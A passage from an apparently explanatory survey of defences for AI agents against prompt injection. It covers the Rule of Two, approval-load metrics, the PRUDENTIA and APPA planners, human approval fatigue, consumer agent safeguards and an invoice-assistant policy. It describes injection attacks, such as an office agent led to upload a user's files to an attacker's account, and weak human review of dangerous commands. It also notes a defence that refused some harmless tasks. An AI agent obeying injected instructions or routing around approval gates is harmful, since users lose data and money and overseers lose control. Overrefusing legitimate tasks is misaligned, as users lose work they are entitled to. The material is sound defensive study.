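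In another case, Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could contact only approved sites. These included Anthropic's API, so researchers could make the agent upload the user's files there, into an attacker's account. An operator who relies on the trifecta therefore has to examine every permitted destination, much as Lampson's customer had to consider that the bill could leak data.

### The Rule of Two

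Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" (2025) turns the trifecta into a deployment rule. According to AgentWiki, an agent may have at most two of three properties within a session, and an agent that needs all three must not operate autonomously. Meta's properties are close to Willison's, but the last one covers any change of state, such as a payment or deletion, as well as communication.

An unsupervised agent can safely combine all three on data-independent tasks, so the rule is false if read as an impossibility claim. For example, if a user types the supplier, the amount and the account number, a planner that never reads outside mail can make the payment safely, even though the same assistant also receives mail from strangers. The rule would still require supervision because it depends on what an agent can do, not on which data influence which call.

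The rule permits too much in other respects. An agent that reads untrusted mail and private files but cannot change anything may still give its user a false summary, and the user may act on it. The rule also covers only a single session, so it allows the delayed attacks that PerMIT guards against.

Finally, the rule assumes that supervision works. It does not specify how many questions a supervisor can answer carefully, but measurements of human approval can help estimate that number.

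### Counting approvals

Kolluri and colleagues measure how much supervision an agent needs. Let τᵢ be the sequence of tool calls that the agent makes on task *i*, and let *v*(τᵢ) be the number of those calls that the policy does not allow without approval. The human-approval load is

load = Σ *v*(τᵢ), adding up only the tasks that the agent completes.

The second measure is the completion rate with at most *k* approvals per task. For *n* tasks, it is

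TCR@*k* = (number of completed tasks with *v*(τᵢ) ≤ *k*) / *n*.

TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes alone. With no limit on *k*, the measure becomes the ordinary completion rate. Kolluri and colleagues observe that earlier studies compared the TCR@0 of protected agents with the ordinary completion rate of unprotected ones. This overstated how much the protection lowered task completion, because a careful operator would also have made the unprotected agent ask for approval.

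The label-aware planner PRUDENTIA tries to keep both failures and approvals low. Before it opens a hidden variable, it has to explain why and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. It can then ask the user to endorse the content, which takes one question and keeps the context trusted, or open the content without asking, after which every consequential call needs approval. If *m* such calls follow, the user answers one question with endorsement and *m* without it. For the email with ten chores, endorsement saves the user nine questions.

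When *m* is zero, asking would waste the user's time. In one recorded run, the user wanted a summary of three appointments and a password link from an email. No consequential calls would follow, so the planner opened the text without asking and finished the task with no approvals.

The table gives average results on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The ordinary agent asks before every consequential call, and the version with labels asks only when a call fails the policy check.

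| Agent and model | No approvals | At most one | No limit | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, o3-mini | 24.3% | 54.4% | 62.5% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary with labels, o3-mini | 35.5% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES, o3-mini | 50.1% | 60.8% | 64.3% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA, o3-mini | 59.1% | 66.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |
| Ordinary, GPT-5 | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| FIDES, GPT-5 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
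| PRUDENTIA, GPT-5 | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA needed only about seven approvals for all the tasks it completed, and one approval per task was enough for nearly all of them. But the benefit depends on the model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed 42.5% of the tasks alone, compared with 50.3% for FIDES.

The load can be misleading by itself because it excludes failed tasks. An agent that completes nothing has a load of zero. Operators should read the load together with the completion rate.

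On WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. The ordinary agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per test, and attacks diverted it in 15% to 61% of tests, depending on the model and the site. PRUDENTIA also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent in every setting. But the benchmark has only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and both are data-independent. The result confirms that a planner can do such tasks without reading untrusted text, but provides no evidence about tasks that depend on that text.

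PRUDENTIA also cost four to ten times as much per task as the labelled ordinary agent when run with GPT-4o, although its average never exceeded about 6 cents. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce this cost.

### People who approve almost everything

Kolluri and colleagues assume that people approve harmless calls and reject those that come from an injection. They acknowledge that frequent approval requests can cause confirmation fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve, but did not test how well people judge the calls.

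Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

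Testers in an artificial project had little to lose, so people protecting their own money may do better. Habit also seems to matter in real work, since Anthropic's usage data show that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show carelessness.

Adding human review to the classifier would have helped very little in this study. People rejected only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Asking people for approval less often would help more, but probably not enough, because even at the start of a session, testers approved five out of six dangerous commands.

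The form of the question may matter as much as the number of questions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous, but they evidently read it. This gives some support to asking one substantial question about an email instead of ten routine ones about calls. But a mistaken endorsement would let all the later calls through.

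### What an agent can do after a block

A blocked agent need not give up or ask a person. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, work out which steps could make a blocked call permissible. As in other label-based systems, reading more data can only make the label on the agent's context more restrictive. Suppose the gate blocks an email because the recipient may not read some of the data in the context, or a payment because the context is untrusted. No amount of further reading will unblock either call, so an agent that keeps searching for more information is wasting its time. The available remedies depend on the reason for the block:

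- **A required step is missing.** The agent can carry out that step, such as registering an invoice, and then try again.
- **The data are too secret or too untrusted.** An approved program can clean them, for example by removing names. Otherwise a person, a fixed rule or a second model can approve the call.
- **A forbidden step has already happened.** Nothing the agent does can undo the record, so it needs a specific waiver.
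- **Reading the data would restrict the agent's later calls.** The agent can read them in a temporary branch, which returns only a value of a fixed type.

The gate searches these remedies and sends the agent the ones that apply. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that the search finds a way to permit the call if the registered remedies allow one. Each approval covers one exact call and expires after use, so an agent can't combine an approved address with a separately approved paragraph, as it could in PerMIT.

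The temporary branch has to start before the agent reads the untrusted data, since a new branch inherits the label of the branch it starts from. The value the temporary branch returns can still be false, and an administrator has to decide whether to treat it as trusted.

On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 multi-step office scenarios that Kravchenko and colleagues designed, agents with APPA completed 87% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model and instructions. With GPT-5.6 Luna, removing the suggested remedies lowered completion from 88% to 35%, and removing the temporary branches lowered it to 56.5%. No attack succeeded in any of these versions, so the remedies raised completion without a measurable loss of security. The scenarios test obstacles that APPA was built to handle, and agents may have fewer ways around a block in other work.

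Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests because current leading models resist its standard attacks without any defence. That supports the case for trained models, at least against attacks that have been public for two years.

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) combined a sandbox with separate components to propose, approve and execute each command. These defenses cut the success rate of disguised dangerous commands from 98.3% to 7.7%, but they also refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks.

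### What consumer agents document

Agents now on sale combine these approaches. OpenAI's dots are personal agents that keep working between conversations. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer, users can set their own rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's help pages, reports that a dot should ask before making a payment or a booking. The user has to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money or changing a password.

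The separate computer is a sandbox and does not keep untrusted text away from the planner. OpenAI says its defences reduce the risk of prompt injection but "do not eliminate it". Protecting money therefore depends mainly on the user. Some approvals also last longer than one action. Once a user approves a login, the dot stays signed in until the session expires.

Users can let ChatGPT act in connected apps with fewer confirmations. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. Actions such as sending a message, deleting a file or making a purchase may need further review. These categories are based on what an action does, not on whether an outsider's text influenced it, so the user may have to approve a harmless email that a label-based policy would let through.

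OpenAI also offers isolation to people at higher risk. Its Lockdown Mode limits outgoing network requests, which removes one part of the trifecta. Willison approves of it because the limits do not depend on a model's judgement. Lockdown Mode does not stop a prompt injection from corrupting an answer, and OpenAI's security chief acknowledges that it makes ChatGPT less useful.

Anthropic has moved towards detection. In October 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for individual and team customers. In this mode, an automatic check replaces questions to the user, and Claude looks for another approach when the check blocks an action.

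### A decision about the invoice assistant

Suppose a small firm wants the office assistant to handle its invoices. The basic policy is that no payment may depend on untrusted data, and all incoming mail is untrusted. The firm keeps a file of supplier account numbers that only its finance staff can edit. For each task, the operator looks for the narrowest exception to this policy that makes the task possible.

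| Task | Type | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Pay an amount and account that the user typed | Data-independent | None |
| Forward invoices to the firm's accountant | Data-independent | None, if the accountant may read them |
| Summarise this week's invoices for the user | Data-independent with a quarantined model | None; the summary stays untrusted |
| Enter due dates in the calendar | Data-independent with a quarantined model | Accept an untrusted date in a calendar entry |
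| Pay a known supplier's monthly invoice, up to 500 euros | Data-dependent, with few responses | Accept an untrusted amount up to the cap; take the account from the supplier file |
| Pay a larger invoice | Data-dependent, with few responses | Match it to a purchase order, or have a person approve the exact payment |
| Change a supplier's account number | Depends on a claim the agent cannot verify | Staff call the supplier on a known number and edit the file |
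| Do whatever the accounts inbox asks | Data-dependent and open-ended | None that is narrow enough; the user types each request |

The monthly invoices matter most because they are the bulk of the work. Endorsing each email would make the payments possible, but it would also let the email influence the account number and any other call. The email only needs to set the amount, up to a fixed limit. The gate allows one such payment per supplier per month, which it can enforce with a simple counter. With twelve suppliers, false invoices can then cost the firm at most 6,000 euros a month. That money would all go to real suppliers, and the firm can try to recover it from them.

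For larger invoices, requiring a matching purchase order is better than asking an employee to click "approve". The purchase order is trusted evidence, and a forged invoice usually won't match it, whereas a tired employee may approve anything that looks routine. The phone call about account numbers has the same purpose. With these rules, a person reviews a few unusual cases each month instead of every invoice.

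The operator can also calculate when to review the small invoices after all. Let *f* be the share of false invoices, *L* the average loss from paying one, *r* the cost of a review and *c* the probability that the reviewer catches a false invoice. Review saves money if

*f* > *r* / (*cL*).

If a review costs 2 euros and a false invoice costs 300, a perfect reviewer is worth paying for once more than about 0.7% of invoices are false. A reviewer with the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers is worth paying for only if more than about 4.9% are false. The firm should therefore record false invoices and occasionally test its reviewers with planted ones.

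Other changes would require a different design. If the assistant could also edit the supplier file, a forged email could redirect every routine payment, and the firm would have to withdraw the exception for monthly invoices. If most invoices came from new suppliers, staff would have so many checks to do that they might stop doing them properly. The firm would then do better to have suppliers submit invoices through a portal that verifies their identity.

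Better evidence about detection could justify giving the assistant the open-ended inbox. Suppose attackers send 200 malicious emails a month, 0.09% succeed, and each success costs 5,000 euros. The expected loss is 900 euros a month, which the firm might accept if the assistant saves more in staff time. With a 500-euro limit on each attack's damage, the expected loss falls to 90 euros. But the 0.09% figure comes from attacks that did not adapt to the model. Before relying on such a figure, the firm would need to test this assistant, with its own tools and mail, against attackers who study it and keep trying.
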